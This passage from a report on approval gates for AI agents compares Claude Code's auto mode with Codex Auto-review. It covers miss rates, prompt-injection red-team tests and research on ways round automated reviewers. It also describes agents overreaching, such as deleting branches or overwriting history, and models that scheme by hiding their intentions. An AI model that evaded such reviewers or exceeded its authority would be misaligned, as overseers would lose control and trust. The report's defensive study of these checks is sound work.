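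Showing reviewers more of the relevant facts has the most direct support. Hossain and colleagues tested lists of arguments, logs and statements of effect, so their result doesn't establish that a before-and-after comparison would work as well. Such a comparison at least shows the reviewer what a command will do to a file or customer record. It helps less when the change is a thousand lines long, or when the action is a payment and the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the customer's story is true.

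## Putting an automated reviewer before the human

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began using a second model in their coding agents to review approval requests, so that few reach a person. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview on 24 March, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex about a month later.

### How auto mode decides

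Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the developer's computer and some on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server and writes a command to delete a batch of them. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log. Auto mode handles the command as follows:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run immediately, as does anything that the user's own narrow allow rules cover. The delete command matches no rule, so it goes to the automated reviewer.
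2. The reviewer gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow, without writing out any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs.
3. If the answer is yes, the reviewer reads the same material again, now with an instruction to reason carefully. If it clears the command this time, the command runs. Otherwise, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

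The reviewer should refuse this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A fixed part of the reviewer's instructions requires it to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. Companies can edit the rest, which lists the places to trust, more than 20 kinds of action to block, and some exceptions.

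### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's messages, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, where most prompt injections arrive. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

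Anthropic tested two alternatives. A reviewer that also read the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on cases of overreach. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked ones users had plainly asked for.

Auto mode withholds some information about where the agent's data came from, to keep hostile text away from the reviewer. If the agent cancels a computing job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Hossain and colleagues' participants caught more malicious requests when they could see where the data came from. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code does add a few facts from its own checks, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

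The retailer couldn't copy this design unchanged, because auto mode treats the user's messages as the source of permission, and the refund agent's user is a customer who may be lying. The refund agent's reviewer would have to base permission on the retailer's policy, get the facts from the order database, and treat the customer's message as a claim to check.

### The first published results

Anthropic tested auto mode on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real cases where the agent had overreached, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

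| Test | Measure | Fast filter alone | With the reasoned check |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check can only release actions the fast filter has flagged, so it lowers the false alarm rate but can also release harmful ones. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter alone would stop about 850 and the full process about 40.

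The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

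### When auto mode calls a person

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A single false alarm usually leads only to another attempt. But because refusals trigger the pause, the user gets no prompt when the reviewer wrongly allows a harmful action.

The limit of three also restricts how many times a hijacked agent can try again. If each new version of a harmful command had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of the first ten 84% of the time. Real attempts would probably be less independent, since a reviewer that blocks one version may also block the next.

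Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode ended such runs when they reached the limit on refusals. According to the current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A team that leaves agents running overnight should therefore set its own limit.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

Codex still runs commands freely inside its sandbox. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as use the network, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow the action.

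Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

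In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The ratios depend on the work and on how a company configures the sandbox. They also don't show how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

OpenAI measured that using mostly synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases involving overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

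Auto-review's 90.3% can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83% of 52 cases, because OpenAI wrote synthetic cases and Anthropic collected real ones. As a measure of usability, OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. But users approve nearly everything, so some of those requests may have been harmful.

The two reviewers also read different material. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, states that its reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could check where "abc123" came from, but hostile text in a tool result could reach it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

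Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that the reviewer also refuses an action if it runs out of time or returns an unreadable answer.

A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. This limits the damage from careless overruling, which could have cancelled most of the automated reviewer's benefit in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

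### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested. But the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

That selection could produce the gap, or even hide a higher rate of serious harm in auto mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session.

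### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these and the attacks Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are better evidence of how the reviewer handles new attacks, because Anthropic had not studied them. If the reviewer had originally missed 12% of them too, it would now miss about 8%.

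Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from another firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each.

| Models and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But the test shows little about the automated reviewer, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average success rate without auto mode covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

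Auto-review had much more room to lower the success rate, which was 69% lower with it than in full access mode, where the agent has neither the sandbox nor a reviewer. So the comparison favours Anthropic's models, but the clearest sign that extra controls helped comes from OpenAI's product.

Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the result. Running each scenario ten times gives less certainty than 720 separate attacks would, because all ten runs can fail for the same reason.

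### What independent researchers found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests to manage servers and software in which the goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the agent's unauthorised actions.

Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows by rule. Agents often edited a file when the expected command wasn't available, and in some systems changing a settings file has the same effect as running the command. Of the 160 actions the reviewer did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

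Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so they don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Their test also dates from April, before Apollo's work with Anthropic. But the test does show a weakness that a better reviewer can't fix, because no reviewer can stop an action that the rules have already allowed.

A command that looks harmless can also do damage. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which could include the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks of this sort, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

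The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. It gives the reviewer a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier copy. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, the harm rate fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of coding tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

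A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. In a test outside Claude Code, Caper's reviewer without the report of effects blocked more dangerous commands than auto mode did. But it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

These results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use, because the researchers ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. They also designed the hidden-harm tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses. They left out Codex because its default sandbox would have kept most of the harmful commands from reaching Auto-review.

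Caper's method works only for effects that the system can undo. The retailer could calculate how a refund would change a customer's account, but it couldn't send the money and then restore the bank's records to their earlier state.

### The change of defaults

Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators could review it first.

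Anthropic then extended the change beyond coding, announcing on 22 October that most Claude apps on the same plans would use auto mode for new sessions from the following week. By 12 November, according to a check recorded in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. All these changes came after Wang and colleagues' catalogue of approval gates, whose data ended in April.

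According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sessions still start in manual mode if they are configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or run without an interactive user. In runs without an interactive user, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it. People who had already chosen another starting mode can keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. In Codex, the Auto-review setting changes who answers approval requests without widening the sandbox.

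### The dispute over replacing human approval

The strongest argument for an automated reviewer is that the human review it replaces can be weak or absent. In Anthropic's tester study, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, and fewer still late in a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. Others turn permission checks off altogether, and auto mode gives them a check they didn't have.

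Speed also matters because an agent that doesn't wait for a person can finish long tasks overnight. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. That figure measures convenience, and it would be even higher with a reviewer that approved everything.

Consistency also has a drawback. A tired person may miss a command they would catch when rested, but a model that misjudges one kind of command will probably misjudge it for every customer, and an attacker who finds such a case can use it repeatedly. Claude Code's reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 but can fall back to the session's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. The model that misunderstood a request may then judge the resulting action. Neither company has published how much more often a reviewer misses mistakes made by the same model.

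Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions include downloading some model files before running the tests, and the download tool is malicious. Each command looks like normal setup work. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI give a further reason not to rely on review alone, warning that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, where a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as something that complements good sandbox design and monitoring but doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic's documentation advises against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

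A model also can't be held accountable for a decision, so the people who use it remain responsible. Some of the customers in Vorwerck's account limit what they let a model approve. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

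### Where the retailer could put its staff

The retailer could use the model as a cautious filter to clear most of the 500 refund requests in its queue and have staff read the rest. The table shows the results if the model performs as it did in Anthropic's first tests, staff catch 75% of harmful refunds and reject 5% of good ones, and each review takes three minutes.

| Arrangement | Requests staff read | Staff time | Harmful refunds paid | Good refunds refused |
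|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff read everything | 500 | 25 hours | 5 | 24 |
| Fast filter, then staff | 60 | 3 hours | 6 | 2 |
| Filter and reasoned check, no staff | 0 | None | 3 | 2 |

With the filter in front, staff would pay one more harmful refund a day but save 22 hours. About 31% of the requests they read would be harmful, up from 4%, so the low-prevalence effect should be weaker. If that raised their catch rate to 90%, about three harmful refunds would get through, the same as with no staff.

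The last row looks best only because its results come from coding, where a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text. The text of a refund request doesn't show whether the customer really received a broken kettle. If the model did as badly on refunds as it did on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, the retailer would pay 14 of the 20 harmful refunds and refuse about 153 good ones. Until the retailer has measured the model on its own cases, it should use the model to sort the queue but not to make decisions, and should keep having a person review every email that contains customer data.

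## Testing whether the review works

The approval rate is the easiest figure to take from an approval log, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones approves 98.1% of all requests. A careless reviewer who catches 10% of the harmful requests and rejects no good ones approves 99.9%.

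| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 10 of 100 | 9,801 of 9,900 | 98.1% |
| Careless | 90 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 99.9% |

The rates differ by less than two percentage points, although the careless reviewer lets through nine times as many harmful requests. To tell the two reviewers apart, the retailer needs requests whose right answer it already knows.

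### Running a seeded test

A seeded test places known bad requests among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers stop. Mitchell and colleagues call such items "canaries" and recommend them for people who oversee agents. The retailer could run the test like this:

1. Write the seeds, and record the right answer to each before the test starts. Past frauds with new names and order numbers are a good source. The set should cover each kind of harm the retailer worries about, such as a second refund for the same order, an altered receipt or a stolen account.
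2. Make sure that no seed can run. The queue software can give each seed an identifier that reviewers don't see, and the gateway can refuse any call with that identifier, whatever the reviewer answers. Before the test, someone should approve a few seeds on purpose to check that no money moves and no customer gets a message.
3. Spread the seeds over the day and over each reviewer's shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Seeds placed only at nine in the morning would miss a decline like that.
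4. Add some requests that the retailer knows to be good, to measure wrong refusals as well.
5. Calculate the catch rate and its interval, meaning the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well.

With six seeds a day among 500 real requests, the retailer has 60 results after ten working days. Suppose the staff catch 54, or 90%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for shares like this one, gives the interval:

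```text
Middle     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
Half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed share (0.9), n is the number of seeds (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The middle is 87.6% and the half-width 7.7 points, so the interval runs from about 80 to 95%. More seeds narrow it, but slowly:

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
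| 54 of 60 | 90% | 80–95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 540 of 600 | 90% | 87–92% |

Sixty seeds are enough to tell a good team from a poor one, but not to settle finer questions, such as whether reviewers tire during a shift. If the staff caught 29 of 30 seeds early in their shifts and 25 of 30 late, a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in five even if fatigue had no effect.

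Results for individual reviewers are even less reliable, because each of the five would see only about 12 seeds. If all five had a true catch rate of 90%, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of them missed three or more, and a manager might send that person for retraining when they had only been unlucky.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have the longest record of this kind of test. Their X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again with the planted image removed. Likewise, a retailer that made a seed by changing the details of a real request would have to return the original to the queue.

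Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They first examined how many images are needed to compare screeners reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for a person call for at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period. At 1.2 seeds a day, a refund reviewer would need over six months of working days to see 159.

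The hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but an average screener saw 345 planted images every six months from two libraries of about 1,000 each. The retailer's staff would recognise a fixed set of 60 seeds much sooner. Rising scores also made the test less informative, because screeners who catch nearly everything are hard to tell apart. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

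Some planted images are recognisable as fake at first sight. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 34% of 600 such images were unrealistic, based on ratings by 51 screeners. Some showed an object at an impossible angle or poking through another item. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Images were unrealistic far more often when the threat was projected onto loose belongings in a tray (65%) than when it was projected inside a bag (8%).

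Unrealistic seeds inflate the score. The hit rate at that airport was 88%, but if the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A refund seed can also be recognizable as fake, for example because the account was created that morning or the order number is out of sequence. Before using a seed, the retailer could ask an experienced colleague who won't take part in the test to pick out the fakes from a mix of real and fake requests.

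Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners stopped 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images. Screeners who did well on planted images also tended to do well in covert tests, so results on planted images were a fair guide to which screeners were better, but they overstated the share of real threats that screeners would stop. The retailer could run a similar test by having a colleague order a kettle and falsely claim that it arrived broken, with any refund going to a company card. Such a claim tests the agent and the rules as well as the reviewer, but each one takes more work than a seed.

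### Seeds change what reviewers expect

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that the low-prevalence effect is also a concern in baggage screening. Planted items make bad cases more common, so they may improve the performance they are meant to measure.

How much this matters depends on the queue. Six seeds a day would raise the share of harmful refund requests from 4% to about 5%, which staff would hardly notice. But if one email in 1,000 is harmful, adding one seed for every 100 real emails would make harmful emails about eleven times as common. The measured catch rate might then be well above the rate on an unseeded queue.

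Airports treat this side effect as a benefit and plant threats partly to keep screeners alert. It would also suit the retailer to keep seeding at a steady rate, because the catch rate would then describe the queue its staff actually face. If it stops after a two-week test, it should expect the catch rate to fall.

Immediate feedback on whether reviewers caught or missed a seed can motivate them, but it also teaches them what seeds look like. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who learn that no planted image is present may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A refund reviewer should therefore see the message "this was not a test" only after the decision is final.

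### Testing people who know about it

Secret tests can damage trust, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour are a form of workplace surveillance. An employer may introduce these measures to improve the review and later use them to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for meeting it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching seeds has a reason to look for seeds rather than fraud.

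Asking staff for consent need not spoil the test. The screeners in the four-year study knew the airport was monitoring them with planted images, and they still missed some. The retailer can tell staff that it plants bad requests, what it does with the results and who sees them, without revealing which requests are seeds. It could also agree to report results for the whole team rather than for each person. Airport practice is harsher. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. The retailer has no good basis for treating individuals this way, because 12 seeds reveal so little about one person.

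### Checking approved and unreviewed actions

Seeds contain only the kinds of harm someone thought of. To find other kinds, the retailer can thoroughly investigate a random sample of real refunds, for instance by inspecting the returned items. The investigator shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided and needs better evidence than the first reviewer had, or both will make the same mistakes.

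Suppose the retailer investigates all 39 daily rejections and a tenth of the 461 approvals. After 20 working days, it has confirmed 300 harmful refunds among the rejections and ten among the 920 or so sampled approvals. Ten in a tenth of the approvals suggests about 100 in total, so the reviewers caught roughly 300 of 400, or 75%. Because the estimate depends on only ten cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 62% and 86%. This method uses no seeds and measures real harm, but it requires 85 investigations a day.

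The sample should also include the 9,400 refunds that run without review. Harm is rarer among these, and finding none in a sample is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a share p of actions is harmful, the chance of finding no harm in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n checks find no harm, the harmful share could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

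| Checks with no harm found | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful refunds a day this would allow |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 94 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

In the retailer's case, 20 of the 9,400 refunds are harmful. A sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time, so a manager might conclude that the threshold was safe. The limits assume that the investigator recognises every harmful refund. If the investigator finds only three in four, each limit rises by a third.

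Because random sampling is inefficient for finding rare harms, it makes sense to check high-risk cases more often. The retailer could draw 200 refunds from the 1,000 with the highest risk scores and 100 from the remaining 8,400, then weight the results by the size of each group. The second sample is still necessary because only it can find harm that the risk score misses.

A company that reviews only flagged cases cannot measure what its software misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic monitors the agents that work inside the company. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, after other software has filtered and summarised them. Reviewers may find serious incidents in those 50, but they cannot use them to estimate how many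 harmful transcripts the monitors failed to flag. That estimate requires a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If 50 were sampled and none was harmful, the rule of three would still allow a harmful share of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Time, agreement and incidents

Other measures take less work because the records already exist. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

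Decision time is most useful at the extremes. If a request takes 30 seconds to read and the reviewer answers in two, the reviewer did not review it. A three-minute decision proves much less, because the reviewer may have spent two of those minutes on the phone. Experienced staff also get faster at routine cases without getting worse at them. And once reviewers know that managers check decision times, they can leave a request open for a while before clicking.

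High agreement between reviewers can be due to chance. Two people who each approve 98% of requests at random will agree 96% of the time. Statistics such as kappa correct for this, but even a high kappa shows only that the reviewers share a standard, which may be wrong. Turan's simulated reviewers often disagreed about what was risky, and their majority verdict matched the reference label for only 74% of actions. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because a request that splits experienced reviewers probably lacks a fact they need or falls under an unclear policy.

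Incidents are the most concrete evidence. When a bad refund comes to light, the retailer can look up who approved it, what that person saw and how long the queue was. But incidents include only the harm that somebody discovered. If the number falls from six a month to two, the reviewers may have improved, or the accounts team may have stopped looking. The retailer should therefore track the number of investigations as well as incidents, and turn each incident into a new seeded test case.

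### Retesting the rules after a change

The rules also need tests, which can run without anyone's attention. A regression test is a saved case that software reruns after every change to check that what used to work still does. For the retailer, each case is a tool call with the facts around it and the expected outcome: allow, ask or deny. The set should include the boundary cases at $100 and $1,000, every incident, and every bad request that reviewers missed but a rule could have caught. Replaying last month's real calls under the new rules will also show how many outcomes would change.

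The retailer can check whether its tests are too weak by deleting one rule at a time in a copy of the system and rerunning the tests. If they all still pass without Rule 2, none of them tests Rule 2.

The tests should run when a tool changes, even if the rules haven't. *Replication of Agentic Security Events (2026)* recreated a case in which a tool changed after a user had approved it. When approval depended on the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. In another setup, approval depended on a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description that changes whenever the text does. The software checked the hash at each call, and harm occurred in none of 16 sessions.

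The same work shows why tests should include variants of each known attack. Several defences matched the form of an action, so an attack with the same purpose but a different form got through. In one example, the defence would have passed a test that used only the original attack, but when the attacker moved the data to a path that wasn't on the website's list of restricted pages, the agent fetched it in all three sessions.

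Tests should also count completed tasks, since an approval gate can look very safe just because the agent gets little done. With one of the models, the agent finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions where a simulated user had to confirm actions, compared with 94 of 234 sessions without any defence.

If an automated reviewer checks requests before the staff do, the retailer can run the whole set of seeds through it after each change of model or instructions. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, and it doesn't retain earlier tests, so the retailer can reuse the same cases unless someone has used them to tune it.

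### Logs that let an outsider repeat the assessment

AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time for every decision. An auditor who wants to repeat the assessment needs more than that. A record of one refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "request_id": "r-20931",
  "call": {
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "order_id": "60417",
    "amount": 400.00
  },
  "tool_description_hash": "9f2c71ab",
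  "policy_version": "refunds-14",
  "rule": "Rule 3",
  "facts_used": {"order_age_days": 12, "price_paid": 400.00},
  "screen_shown": "r-20931.html",
  "reviewer": "staff-07",
  "opened": "2026-11-16T14:21:08Z",
  "answered": "2026-11-16T14:23:40Z",
  "answer": "approve",
  "reason": "Photo shows the damage",
  "later_outcome": null
}
```

The auditor can use the policy version and the facts to run the call through the same rules and check that the engine gives the same outcome. The saved screen shows what the reviewer could have known, which matters if the display has changed since. The last field stays empty until an investigation or a complaint settles whether the refund was harmful.

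The log also has to include refunds that ran without review, or the auditor can assess only the reviewers and not the whole gate. The auditor should draw the sample, because a company that picks its own cases can pick easy ones.

The retailer should keep the list of seeds and right answers apart from the log, so that reviewers can't look them up. It could give the auditor a copy or a hash of the list before the test begins. Otherwise it could quietly drop the seeds that its staff missed, or decide afterwards that they had been acceptable.

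Mitchell and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log of its actions. The log contains customers' names and purchases, so the retailer has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

### Acting on a bad result

The retailer should choose its pass mark before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. The cost formula gives the minimum catch rate that makes a given kind of request worth escalating. If that minimum is 70%, a score of 54 out of 60 passes because its interval starts at 80%, and a score of 30 out of 60 fails because its interval ends at 62%. A score of 48 out of 60 has an interval of 68 to 88%, so the retailer needs more seeds before it can decide.

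Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a canary could be given a break, a different task or retraining. That may help if the reviewer is tired. When the whole team misses canaries, the pattern of misses is a better guide to what should change.

If the misses come mainly late in shifts or on busy days, the retailer should escalate fewer requests. It could automatically allow or refuse those where a review saves the least money, so that staff have more time for the rest. Hiring more reviewers would have a similar effect but cost more.

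If staff miss one kind of seed at all hours, the request may lack the fact they need to catch it. Reviewers can't spot a stolen account if the screen doesn't show that someone changed its email address an hour earlier. The retailer can add that detail and repeat the test with new seeds of the same kind. If it also changes the shift pattern that week, it won't be able to tell which change helped.

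Reviewers sometimes miss facts that software can check. If they overlook a second refund on the same order, a rule that compares the total refunded with the price paid will catch every such case the database records, and a person no longer needs to review the request.

Some decisions cannot be made reliably by a rule or by a reviewer working from a screen. Suppose staff keep approving seeded test emails that would send a customer's order history to a stranger, because nothing in the retailer's records shows who owns the new address. Refunding a bad kettle claim costs money, but the retailer cannot recall a sent email. It should stop the agent from sending these emails and have an employee phone the customer on the number in the account before sending anything. The agent can still look up the orders.

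## What the law counts as meaningful human review

A seeded test measures how many harmful actions a reviewer stops, but the legal question is mostly whether a person really took the decision. That question arises mainly when the decision seriously affects someone. Suppose the retailer sells in the EU, the UK and California, and its agent also handles applications to pay by instalments. A customer whose application fails may have a right to human review, but usually nobody has that right when a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

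### Decisions about people and technical actions

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, treats a system as making a decision about a person only if it evaluates personal information in some way. A business that rejects certain payment cards is applying a rule a person set in advance, so a person made the decision. A lettings platform makes the decision itself when it uses someone's rental history and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent a property.

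By that distinction, when the retailer refuses refunds on orders over 90 days old, software is carrying out a human decision. If a model classifies a customer as probably lying based on the customer's past claims, the system has made the decision.

For the special rules to apply, the decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO's examples include refusing a benefit, freezing a bank account and automatically refusing an online credit application. Refusing a $42 refund probably doesn't qualify, although a customer with a legal right to the money might dispute that. The same decision can affect some people more than others, and the ICO advises companies that can't reliably identify who would be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone.

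Restarting a server or deleting a branch of code involves no decision about a person, so these rules don't require anyone to approve either action. Emailing a customer's order history to a stranger isn't a decision about the customer either, but data protection law still requires the retailer to keep the data secure. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises what the ICO expects of companies that use agents, including permissions and approval thresholds that match what an agent can do with personal data. The retailer's approval rule for such emails could help it meet its security duties.

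The ICO also wants companies to assess an agent's whole workflow. Suppose the agent flags a customer for frequent claims, lowers their credit limit and then closes their account. Each tool call might look minor, but together they cut off the customer's access to credit. A person who approved only the flag might not have been meaningfully involved in the outcome. A gate that checks each call separately can miss this combined effect, just as it can miss a leak spread over several steps.

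### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

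A human click isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require more than token involvement. The ICO, summarising these guidelines and its own earlier guidance, adds that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation against all the available data and not apply it routinely.

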